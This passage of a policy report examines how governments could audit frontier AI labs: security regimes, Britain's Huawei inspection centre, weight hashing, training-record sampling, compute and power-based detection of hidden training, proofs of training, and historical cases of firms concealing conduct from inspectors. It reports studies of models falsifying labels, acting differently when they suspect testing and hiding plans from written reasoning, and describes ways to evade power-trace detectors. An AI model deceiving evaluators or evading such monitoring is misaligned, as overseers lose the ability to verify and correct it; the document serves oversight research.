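One proposal outlines three regimes for AI labs, plus voluntary cooperation. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of the largest models to submit a security plan, accept audits and in-person inspections, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Government hackers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could test the labs' systems by attacking them. A lab might get 30 days to fix a critical failure. A direct government role has some precedent, since Stein and colleagues found that public bodies judge the results of cybersecurity audits at nuclear plants.

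The second regime would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, and the third would have an industry group certify its own members. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest regime to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden, and they leave the choice to whoever has to judge the risk. They had little public data on how secure companies became under any of the regimes, so their ranking is mostly informed opinion, though there is better evidence against self-assessment.

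A government that wanted to check only its own contractor labs might prefer the second regime, but it would need to word the conditions carefully. Federal agencies already use some frontier models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that a developer can offer a model this way without applying the full set of controls to its internal development systems. A thief could then steal the model from the lab even if the government's copy were well protected.

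### The British centre that inspected Huawei's code

Britain ran similar inspections for years on phone and broadband network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company. British operators had installed a lot of it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists looked for weaknesses in its products and source code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

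The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. One recruit failed the vetting after starting work and had to leave. Six people resigned in 2019, and staffing fell to 34 before recovering to 39. The centre still finished 42 product evaluations that year. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked annually whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering and reported no major concerns.

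The inspectors read source code, the instructions that programmers write, but the equipment runs a binary, a file that other software builds from the source code. If the two don't match, the inspectors may be studying the wrong program.

They first tried to prove a match in 2011 but couldn't, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it since 2017, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

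Even with the full code, the inspectors had to build each product themselves and get an equivalent binary. Huawei's disorderly way of building software prevented this. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier products, some of its tools could produce different results from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The inspectors had matched one product by 2018, but no British operator could install that version because it didn't work with the rest of their systems. By the end of 2019 they had verified eight builds, still as a special project. Meanwhile, Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse all five.

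The board reported in 2019 and 2020 that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, partly because of the trouble with matching. The inspectors also kept finding serious weaknesses, some of which returned in later versions. In 2018 alone they found several hundred weaknesses and other faults. The NCSC rejected Huawei's first repair plan for an important product, and Huawei gave few details of how it would spend the $2 billion it had promised for better engineering. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

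The centre was good at finding faults. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the inspectors reported in 2020, but its engineering showed no overall improvement that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei also delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and a contract dispute or negotiation limited which products the NCSC could choose to inspect. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. American sanctions had forced the company to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some products.

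The inspectors had the skills, the clearances and eventually the code, but they couldn't make Huawei improve its engineering. Security auditors at an AI lab probably won't be able to make the lab improve either, unless somebody can penalise it for repeating its mistakes.

### Checking that the lab uses the model it showed

A government that tests a lab's model also needs to know that the lab is running that same model. This is easier to check with weights than it was with Huawei's software, because the auditors don't have to rebuild anything. A program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the weights file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The auditors compare the hash of the copy they tested with the hashes of the weights on some of the lab's servers, chosen at random. They also need to trust whatever calculates the hash on those servers, so a tamper-resistant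 chip in each server could sign the result.

But labs often run several versions of a model. A lab may compress the weights to save money, which changes the hash but barely changes the behaviour. It may also train a special version for the army, or send easy questions to a smaller model. Filters and hidden instructions affect the answers too. Auditors would need a list of all these versions and settings, with a hash for each set of weights. Without it, they would soon be in the same position as the inspectors with five base stations.

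As a cross-check, the auditors could send the same few thousand questions to both the copy they tested and the model in use. Large differences in the answers would need an explanation. The comparison would probably miss a rare hidden behaviour.

A perfect match would prove only that the auditors had tested the right model. The NCSC made the same point about Huawei, whose code could match the binary exactly and still be insecure. A match also would not show how the lab had trained the model. Auditors would need the training records for that.

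### Auditors as targets

Each auditor with access to a lab's secrets gives attackers another person to bribe and another account to hack. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems that illustrate this risk.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in an app written with AI had turned off the server's login requirement. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. METR didn't notice because it often ran very large tests, had free credits and could not set a spending limit on the key.

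In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began a sustained attack on METR. They tried stolen passwords, sent fake messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. At the time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished test results, which by another mistake included some sensitive output from AI models. METR took the route offline after a tip about the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw.

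METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added monitoring. It was already more careful than most small organisations. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers testing a model can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions without revealing confidential information.

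METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor assesses whether a company has designed suitable security controls as of a particular date. It had the certificate in February, a month before the first attack. The researcher's personal server was outside many of those controls, so this is another case in which an organization passed an audit but its security still failed.

How much auditors add to a lab's risk of a leak depends on how many people and programs can already read its weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year. Ten auditors would raise the yearly risk from about 33 to 34 per cent at a lab where 400 have access, but from 2 to 3 per cent at a lab where 20 do. The first lab therefore has little security reason to refuse ten auditors, though the second has a better argument.

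Like resident officials, auditors can reduce the risk of secrets being stolen by working at the lab, on the lab's computers. Someone who hacked the auditors' own office would then find their notes but not the model weights, and a lab with five outside evaluators wouldn't have its secrets in five more places. But the lab can watch what the auditors do, and it controls the computers on which they see the evidence.

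The Banbury centre is a model for a possible compromise. In 2018 it moved into a new building that both the British government and Huawei's headquarters had approved, and Huawei accepted it as secure enough to hold all of its source code. A lab and a government could set up a similar room on the lab's premises, with no internet connection and only computers that both sides had inspected. The auditors would bring their own software and take out only written findings that had been checked for secrets. The government would keep the record of what the auditors had looked at, as it would with a resident official.

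## Access to training records and to models in internal use

A security audit can show that a lab guards its weights well, but it would not reveal that the lab had trained them badly. To find out how a lab built a model and what its staff do with it, an inspector has to read files that engineers keep mostly to restart crashed runs and work out why a model got worse. Each lab organises these files differently, and engineers delete many of them. Saving a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour for sixty days, for example, would fill almost three petabytes. A government should therefore agree with the lab, before a run starts, which files the lab will keep and for how long.

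### What each record can show

| Record | What an inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Job log | Which jobs ran, when, on how many chips, and who started them |
| Data lists and the data | What the model learned from, and whether someone added forbidden or poisoned material |
| Code versions and approvals | Who changed the training or scoring code, and who agreed to it |
| Practice tasks and transcripts of the model's attempts | Which behaviour the training rewarded |
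| Checkpoints | When an ability or a bad habit appeared, and whether it later disappeared |
| Test results | Whether the lab reported all its scores, including the bad ones |
| Notes on decisions during the run | What staff noticed going wrong, and what they changed in response |

Labs are most likely to lack the notes on decisions, because a run can recover from a fault without anyone writing down why.

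### Training-run assessments

These records matter most when a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In September 2026 Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41 to 51 per cent of samples included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

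Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders study the later stages of training as well as the finished model. A finished model secretly working against its developers could escape notice only if it chose its moments well and nobody could follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might choose its moments less well, or its reasoning might be easier to follow. Apollo is very uncertain about this, but thinks it likely enough that evaluators should start practising now. The paper describes three kinds of assessment.

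Checkpoint evaluations need the least access. The evaluator runs the same tests on copies of the model saved at different points in training and looks for behavior that appears and then fades. The lab could instead run the tests itself and return the transcripts, which exposes fewer secrets but prevents the evaluator from following up on an odd answer.

In a data inspection, the evaluator reads the example answers that the lab taught the model to imitate, the practice tasks with their scoring code, and the transcripts of the model's attempts. Checkpoint tests can show that a model games artificial tests, but only the transcripts show whether it did so in real training and scored well for it. The transcripts may also reveal the cause. A lab can easily remove one faulty set of examples, but it has a much bigger problem if hundreds of practice tasks each slightly reward the same habit. Apollo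 worries that product teams will face pressure to blame whichever cause is easier to fix.

A process review covers the decisions staff made during training. Suppose engineers read a model's written reasoning, see that it plans to cheat, and train it on examples of more honest reasoning. Doing this once is sensible, but after twenty rounds they may have taught the model to keep such plans out of its written reasoning, even though every dataset looks harmless. A reviewer with a list of the decisions could count the rounds, though Apollo admits that nobody knows how many are too many.

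Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. It also concedes that nobody has yet found a real model of the kind it fears, so nobody can confirm that the methods would catch one. The practical case is stronger, because evaluators can work while training continues and so need not delay a release. They can also begin with an old run, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

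### Access levels and assurance levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3. At AL1 the evaluator can question the model but learns little about how the lab built it. AL2 adds substantial technical information and a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. At AL3 the evaluator can study the model's weights and internal activity, retrain it, and read comprehensive documentation.

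Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues found access periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and some evaluators get no access before release. Even generous arrangements can provide a low level of access. In June 2026, METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and could read its raw reasoning, but METR could use the model only through an online interface (METR 2026).

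The access levels describe how much a lab opens up about one model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits by how far the conclusions depend on the company's word:

| Assurance level | Time and rough cost | What auditors could probably find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undeclared runs and any deliberate concealment |
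| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of results | Undeclared runs and faults outside the sample |
| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most corner-cutting, and undeclared major runs | Sophisticated tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

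Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, though both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment.

A lab could give an evaluator AL3 access to one model and never mention another. A government that depends on a contractor lab for defence work would therefore want assurance level 3, the lowest level at which auditors could expect to find a large undeclared training run. The tools for that do not exist yet, but the government can at least adopt a rule that Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors draw an adverse conclusion instead of leaving the question open.

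### How many records an inspector has to read

An inspector can sample training records the same way as an access list, but there are far more records than list entries. In an invented example, a job log holds N = 10,000 records, of which d = 20 are improper, perhaps because those jobs used data the lab had promised to leave out. The inspector reads n records chosen at random.

Each improper record stays out of the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all 20 stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^20. The inspector wants that probability to be no more than 5 per cent. With a small correction because no record gets drawn twice, the sample needed is

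n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/d)) ≈ 9,990.5 × 0.139 ≈ 1,390.

That assumes the inspector recognises every improper record she reads. If she recognises only half of them, she must read twice as many records, about 2,800. If only one record is improper, she must read 9,500 even if she is certain to recognise it. If she has only an even chance of recognising it, she has only an even chance of catching it even after reading all 10,000.

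An inspector can do better by reading every record for the largest jobs and the most sensitive code, then sampling the rest. A second reader would also help if the two don't miss the same things.

### Looking for jobs that nobody logged

An inspector who samples only the log cannot find a job that was never entered in it. The inspector could read all 10,000 records, find every one accurate, and still be wrong about what the lab did. To solve this completeness problem, the inspector needs figures from outside the log.

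The usual method is reconciliation, which compares what the chips could have done with what the lab says they did. Suppose a cluster has 20,000 chips. Over a 720-hour month they can supply 14.4 million chip-hours, and the logged jobs add up to 12.9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 1.5 million chip-hours could hold a run of

1.5 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

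That much computation would take the whole cluster 75 hours, or about 2,100 chips a full month. It is about 2 per cent of 10^26 operations, the threshold proposed in ARI's blueprint for frontier models.

Most of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Chips break, wait for the next job, or stand idle while engineers restart a crashed run. If this cluster is normally idle a tenth of the time, that accounts for all but 60,000 of the missing chip-hours. But an inspector who simply assumes that a tenth of each month's chip-hours were idle could miss up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations a year, a quarter of ARI's threshold. The lab should have to show which chips were idle and when, using repair tickets and records from the software that assigns jobs.

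Inspectors can then test that explanation against outside measurements. A cloud company's invoices show how many chips the lab rented, so they could reveal an undeclared cluster. But customers usually pay for reserved chips even when they're idle, so the invoices don't show whether the chips were working. Network traffic is more useful for that, because chips that train a large model together exchange a lot of data at every step. The lab normally controls the network equipment, so inspectors would want their own taps on it.

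A power meter can also separate idle chips from busy ones. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts at work and 100 watts when idle. If the chips were idle for the missing 1.5 million chip-hours, the cluster would use about 900 megawatt-hours less than the 10,000 or so it would use at full work. A good meter would easily register that difference. It is harder to estimate how much energy the declared work should have used. A 5 per cent error in that estimate would be about 450 megawatt-hours, half the difference the inspectors are looking for.

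Reconciliation works only for large training runs. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each fragment of text, so retraining a model that uses 100 billion weights on a billion fragments would need about 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 420 of the 14.4 million chip-hours. That much retraining might well be enough to give a model a hidden loyalty, and reconciliation would not detect it. Evidence of the retraining would have to come from the checkpoints, the data and the record of who changed what.

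### Measuring the chips from outside

Chips report their own power use, but the lab controls the reporting software and could make it replay old readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the current with a probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia chip. From five seconds of readings, they could tell with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something else.

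They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest disguise to detect mixed ordinary use of the model with quick updates to a small add-on. A detector trained on the other three disguises caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rate rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power at each update.

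Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared a chip's supply current with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The method found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to watch a few chips chosen at random or wait for stronger evidence before reacting.

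The reference recordings are a weak point. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the detector raises constant alarms, so they soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second stretches of training to a set of 340 was enough to hide one kind of covert run completely.

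A government would find it easier to put one meter on a data centre's main power supply than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a pattern in power use that training produces about once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. In simulations of a site that claimed only to be running models for users, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. An operator could obscure this pattern by varying the work in each step. In small experiments, this took 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result, and a day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs.

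No evidence from a real data centre supports these figures yet. The method would also help less at a site where the lab openly trains models, because a hidden training run would have much the same rhythm as the declared ones.

### Tamper-evident logs and proofs of training

Auditors can use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to protect a log as well as to compare two copies of a model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which software calculates a hash for each training record and combines the hashes step by step until one remains. The lab signs this final hash. If it also sends the hash to the government every night, nobody can later alter a record without causing a mismatch. An inspector needs only about 14 other hashes to check one record out of 10,000.

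Sending a hash of the log costs almost nothing, and programmers have used similar structures for decades, so a government could require it now. The hash proves that a record has not changed since the night the lab sent the hash, but not that the record was true when someone wrote it or that the log included every job.

Inspectors can also ask the lab to prove that the recorded data produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure that does this a proof-of-training-data. The basic method is to repeat part of the run. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, the lab retrains from the first with the listed data and code, and the result should come very close to the second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version in which the retraining runs on the lab's own cluster and the inspector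 handles only hashes, so the data and weights stay secret.

Repeating 1 per cent of a run takes about 1 per cent of its computing power, plus storage for all the checkpoints. But if the lab falsified one segment out of 1,000 and the inspector repeats ten at random, the chance of picking the false one is only 1 per cent. Checking every segment would mean repeating the whole training process, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes as the worst case. The paper also warns that a lab might secretly train the model on other data before the first checkpoint it submits.

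Choi and colleagues offer partial answers to both problems. The lab can commit in advance to the random numbers it will use in training, which makes it harder to substitute a prepared starting point. Inspectors can also test a checkpoint on the data that the lab says it used most recently. The checkpoint should do unusually well, because a model briefly memorizes what it has just been trained on, and the test takes much less computation than retraining. These methods caught a wide variety of attacks in experiments, but Brundage and colleagues place proof of training at assurance level 3, among the tools that still need development.

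A zero-knowledge proof would go further by letting a lab prove a mathematical statement about its data or model without revealing either. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a lab trained a model is far harder than proving how the model produced an answer, because training is long, often involves randomness, and requires vastly more computation. The work is still at the prototype stage. One system the survey describes can show whether a lab trained a model under fairness rules, but it works on decision trees, which are tiny compared with a frontier model.

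### Proving which model gave an answer

Inspectors may also want to confirm that an answer in the lab's logs came from the model and instructions recorded beside it. They could run the model again with the same instructions and compare the answers. But chips round off numbers, and the order in which they add them changes the rounding, so a rerun on different equipment may give a slightly different result even if the records are accurate (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026). A dishonest operator could hide changes within whatever difference the inspector tolerates.

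*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this variation is predictable. Two runs matched exactly if they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few routines for handling compressed weights. Cankaya also used an ordinary processor to reproduce a full calculation by a model with four billion weights, down to the last digit.

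This adds almost no work for the lab, which already knows most of these settings and has to record only one more number for each step. However, the evidence is only months old, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix several types of chip and customised software. An exact match would prove that the recorded model gave the recorded answer to the recorded request, but the check would not detect requests left out of the log.

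### Who runs which model, and with what permissions

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. To follow a model's use inside the lab, an inspector needs a register of that use.

For every person and every AI agent that can run an unreleased model, the register should give the exact checkpoint, who approved the access and when it expires. It should also list what the user can do through the model, such as changing code, starting jobs, reaching the internet or copying weights. If one agent can start others, the register has to record which agent started which, so that an investigator can trace each agent back to the person who made the original request.

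The inspector can check this register much as she checks the job log. She looks through the login records of the servers that run the models for accounts that are missing from the register. She can also compare the amount of text the servers produced with the amount in the activity logs. If the servers produced 50 billion fragments of text in a week and the logs contain 46 billion, somebody has to find the other 4 billion, which may turn out to be routine tests that a team forgot to log.

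Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer should be able to say that a model never tried to undermine its control during internal deployment. The developer could not prove this if even one day of the deployment went unrecorded.

Inspectors also need notice before staff start using a new model. A lab could avoid giving notice by calling early use "testing", so the trigger could be the first time anyone outside the training team uses a checkpoint for real work, or the first time a checkpoint gets permission to change code or start jobs. The lab's software could send the notice automatically when someone grants that permission.

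Tests during the notice period won't catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This suggests that inspectors might learn more from a few weeks of closely recorded use by a small group, with narrow permissions, than from spending the same time only on tests. Testing should still come first for a model that might be able to break into other systems.

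### Comparing two estimates of automated research

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduced company figures in which every category of research activity had grown since January. The think tank IFP wants companies to publish more information like this. But outsiders can't check these figures, and METR found at Anthropic that staff can greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

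ARI would require confidential quarterly filings, modeled on those public companies make to financial regulators. They would cover the automation of data preparation, algorithm design, experiments, and safety testing. A big change between filings would require a separate notice within four business days. The main figures would be ones an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. In ARI's scenario, the resident examiners file their own estimate for the same quarter.

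Suppose a lab reports that autonomous work used 30 per cent of its research computing. Before seeing this figure, the examiners draw 500 chip-hours at random from the job log, so that large jobs count in proportion to their size. For each chip-hour, they decide whether a person or an AI agent chose the experiment. They judge that an agent chose it in 210 cases, or 42 per cent. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap.

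The cause might be a difference in definitions. For example, the lab might call an experiment human-directed when an agent designed it and an engineer clicked to approve it. The examiners can then ask how long the engineer usually takes. If agents submit 6,000 code changes a week and ten engineers each spend 20 hours a week on review, each change gets an average of two minutes. ARI's test of meaningful oversight is whether reviewers have time to assess each action properly. Examiners can largely answer that from this calculation, without reading the code.

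If the two estimates both come from the lab's log, they are less independent than they look, because a job missing from the log would lower both and they could still agree perfectly. The examiners should therefore base part of their estimate on another source, such as power readings or interviews with randomly selected researchers about their last few experiments.

Officials should discuss a gap with the lab before penalizing it. ARI proposes punishing companies that knowingly file false statements or fail to keep the required records, and protecting those that correct honest mistakes. No company would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. That seems right, since a lab that expected punishment for an alarming number would have a reason not to measure it.

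### Trade secrets and privacy

Labs have good reasons to worry about opening these records. Having inspectors work on the lab's own machines protects bulk data, but as Apollo Research points out, an inspector who learns a new training method can't forget it. The lab then depends on confidentiality agreements and the inspector's honesty to keep the method secret.

The deepest inspections carry most of the risk of leaking a lab's know-how, because an inspector can hardly make sense of transcripts from a model's training without knowing how the lab scored and filtered them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who serve several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. They suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts, limiting each person's access to what they need, and dividing duties among the team. But if one inspector sees only the data and another sees only the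 code, they may both miss a fault that involves the two together.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "clean teams", an idea from company mergers. Members may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. For example, someone who had studied one contractor lab's methods should not then help the government choose between that lab and its rivals. ARI's plan would also exempt the quarterly filings from freedom-of-information requests, and the public would see only summaries, mainly about safety and oversight.

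Training data and usage logs also contain personal information. An inspector checking whether a model deceives people doesn't need to read a named customer's medical questions. Apollo suggests that the evaluator write grading instructions for another AI model. That model would grade every transcript on the lab's machines, and the lab would return only the scores. The evaluator needs some raw examples to improve the instructions, so the lab could remove names from the highest-scoring transcripts and those on which two graders disagreed, then send them.

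A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Enclaves might eventually let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

For now, a government would have to rely mostly on trusted inspectors working in a controlled room under written limits. It should settle those limits before it recruits the team, because privacy law may prevent inspectors from seeing some datasets, and export rules may bar foreign nationals from certain files.

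## How a lab could hide its conduct, and what would deter it

An inspector with a secure room, a login and a full set of logs might still see only what the lab wants her to see. Organisations have hidden things from inspectors in at least five ways: arranging for advance warning, behaving differently when tested, keeping conversations off the record, misreporting figures that nobody else could recompute, and organising their business to fall outside the rules. The best-documented cases come from outside AI development, but they show what was hidden and how it was discovered.

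### Advance warning at the Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine, which had a long record of safety violations. The federal mine safety agency, MSHA, found that when its inspectors reached the property, staff on the surface warned the crews underground. Dispatchers testified that they would face consequences if they failed to give the warning. The crews fixed or hid hazards before the inspectors reached them, and the company changed the airflow in the areas that inspectors planned to visit.

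The company also recorded some hazards only in its internal production records, although the law required it to record every hazard in an examination book open to inspectors. Miners could have reported all this on an anonymous telephone line, but the agency received no complaint from them about conditions underground for about four years. Managers had made clear that miners could lose their jobs for raising safety concerns.

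Investigators established the full facts only after the explosion, when they interviewed 269 people and reviewed some 88,000 pages of documents. The mine's head of security told them that company policy forbade warnings. Other evidence showed that he had ordered guards to give warnings, and a federal court convicted him of lying.

Warning a mine about an inspection was already a crime, but the practice continued. The law firm Huddleston Bolen (2013) gives the maximum penalty as a $1,000 fine, six months in prison, or both. ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on, and on* (2012) reported new cases two years after the explosion, although prosecutors had by then charged the mine's superintendent with conspiring to give warnings.

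A resident official can check an AI lab's work without warning the lab if the official's login sets off no alerts. Old records help too, because a lab can tidy up today's work before a visit but can't change last month's job log without being detected if the government already holds the log's hash. A government should also be suspicious if a lab has thousands of employees and none of them send complaints to its inspectors.

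### Volkswagen's test mode

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. Regulators tested these models and approved them. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road they cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

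Researchers who were not looking for fraud exposed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. Their 2014 results showed two Volkswagens far over the limit. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and kept asking questions after a recall failed to solve the problem. Volkswagen admitted the scheme in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

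Inspectors at a lab could copy the engineers by comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in logged everyday work of a similar kind, after checking that both used the same weights. Staff can also fake their performance in tests, as the guards at Y-12 did in their rigged exercises.

A model might also behave better during tests without anyone at the lab intending it, which is one reason Apollo Research wants evaluators to see more than the final checkpoint. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, and wants companies to treat the tools that record what models do as critical to security. Comparing a model's activity log with the tests proves very little if the model can edit the log.

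### Google's deleted chats

Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. When the games company Epic sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google had a legal duty to keep relevant evidence, but it left employees to decide, chat by chat, what to save. Epic's lawyers noticed how few chats Google had handed over and asked why.

In March 2023, Judge James Donato ruled that Google had failed in its duty to preserve chats. Some of the surviving messages showed employees asking each other to turn chat history off before they discussed sensitive subjects. Google maintained that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve chats. That December, the judge told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

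Nobody could recover the deleted chats, but the court could tell they were missing and penalize the deletion. A contract could require a lab to keep all work messages about training, security and internal deployment for a few years, and similarly let officials draw an adverse conclusion from any gap. Banks already have to follow similar rules. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages.

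A retention rule won't capture two executives talking in a car park. An official could still interview them separately.

### Trading risk that outsiders couldn't recompute

Large banks report their "value at risk", typically the loss that their trading should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Regulators have used this figure to set how much capital a bank must hold, so a low figure saves the bank money. The figure comes from the bank's own model and positions, and an outsider can't recompute it. But anyone with the bank's daily results can later check how often losses exceeded the forecast. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate forecast about 2.5 times.

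The economists Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng made this comparison and found that in the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its forecasts substantially more often. This suggests that banks understated their risk when they most needed to save capital. The pattern was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators would have most wanted accurate figures.

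A run of bad days doesn't prove that a particular bank lied, because markets may have become wilder or its model may have been poor. The link with capital is harder to explain innocently. Regulators also raise a bank's capital requirement after too many failed forecasts, so the reward for understating risk changes at a known point, and the economists found that banks' reporting fitted that incentive too.

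Labs also produce figures that outsiders can't recompute, such as how much AI speeds up their research. An inspector can ask the lab for forecasts that can be checked later, such as the next checkpoint's scores or how many actions by its AI agents the monitors will block next month. One wrong forecast means little, but the inspector should investigate if the forecasts always err in the lab's favour. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, mainly so that surprises would stand out.

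Forecasts don't help much when a statement is true but leaves out something awkward. One example is the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August report, which Brinsa compared with the private version. An inspector would need to read both versions to find such an omission.

### Loans just below the threshold

American bank regulators jointly review large loans that several banks share. The reviews covered loans of $20 million or more until 2018, when regulators raised the threshold to $100 million. The economists Ivan Ivanov, Benjamin Ranish and James Wang found that banks sized loans to avoid review.

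A bank that lends $19 million instead of $20 million to stay under a threshold breaks no rule and makes no false statement, so an examiner who looked at that loan alone would find nothing wrong. The practice shows up only in data on many loans, as an unexplained cluster just below the threshold.

Many proposed AI rules depend on a threshold, such as 10^26 operations for a training run. A lab could stop slightly short of it or divide the work among several runs, and might have good technical reasons for either. Heavier penalties wouldn't deter this, since it breaks no rule. The rule should therefore count all the computing that went into a model, including work by affiliates and on earlier models that it builds on. Officials also need permission to inspect runs below the threshold.

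### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Having resident inspectors isn't enough to stop a lab from hiding its conduct. In 2007 the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had resident inspectors from the NRC, the nuclear regulator. Exelon owned the plant, and its guards came from Wackenhut, the guard company from the rigged exercises at Y-12.

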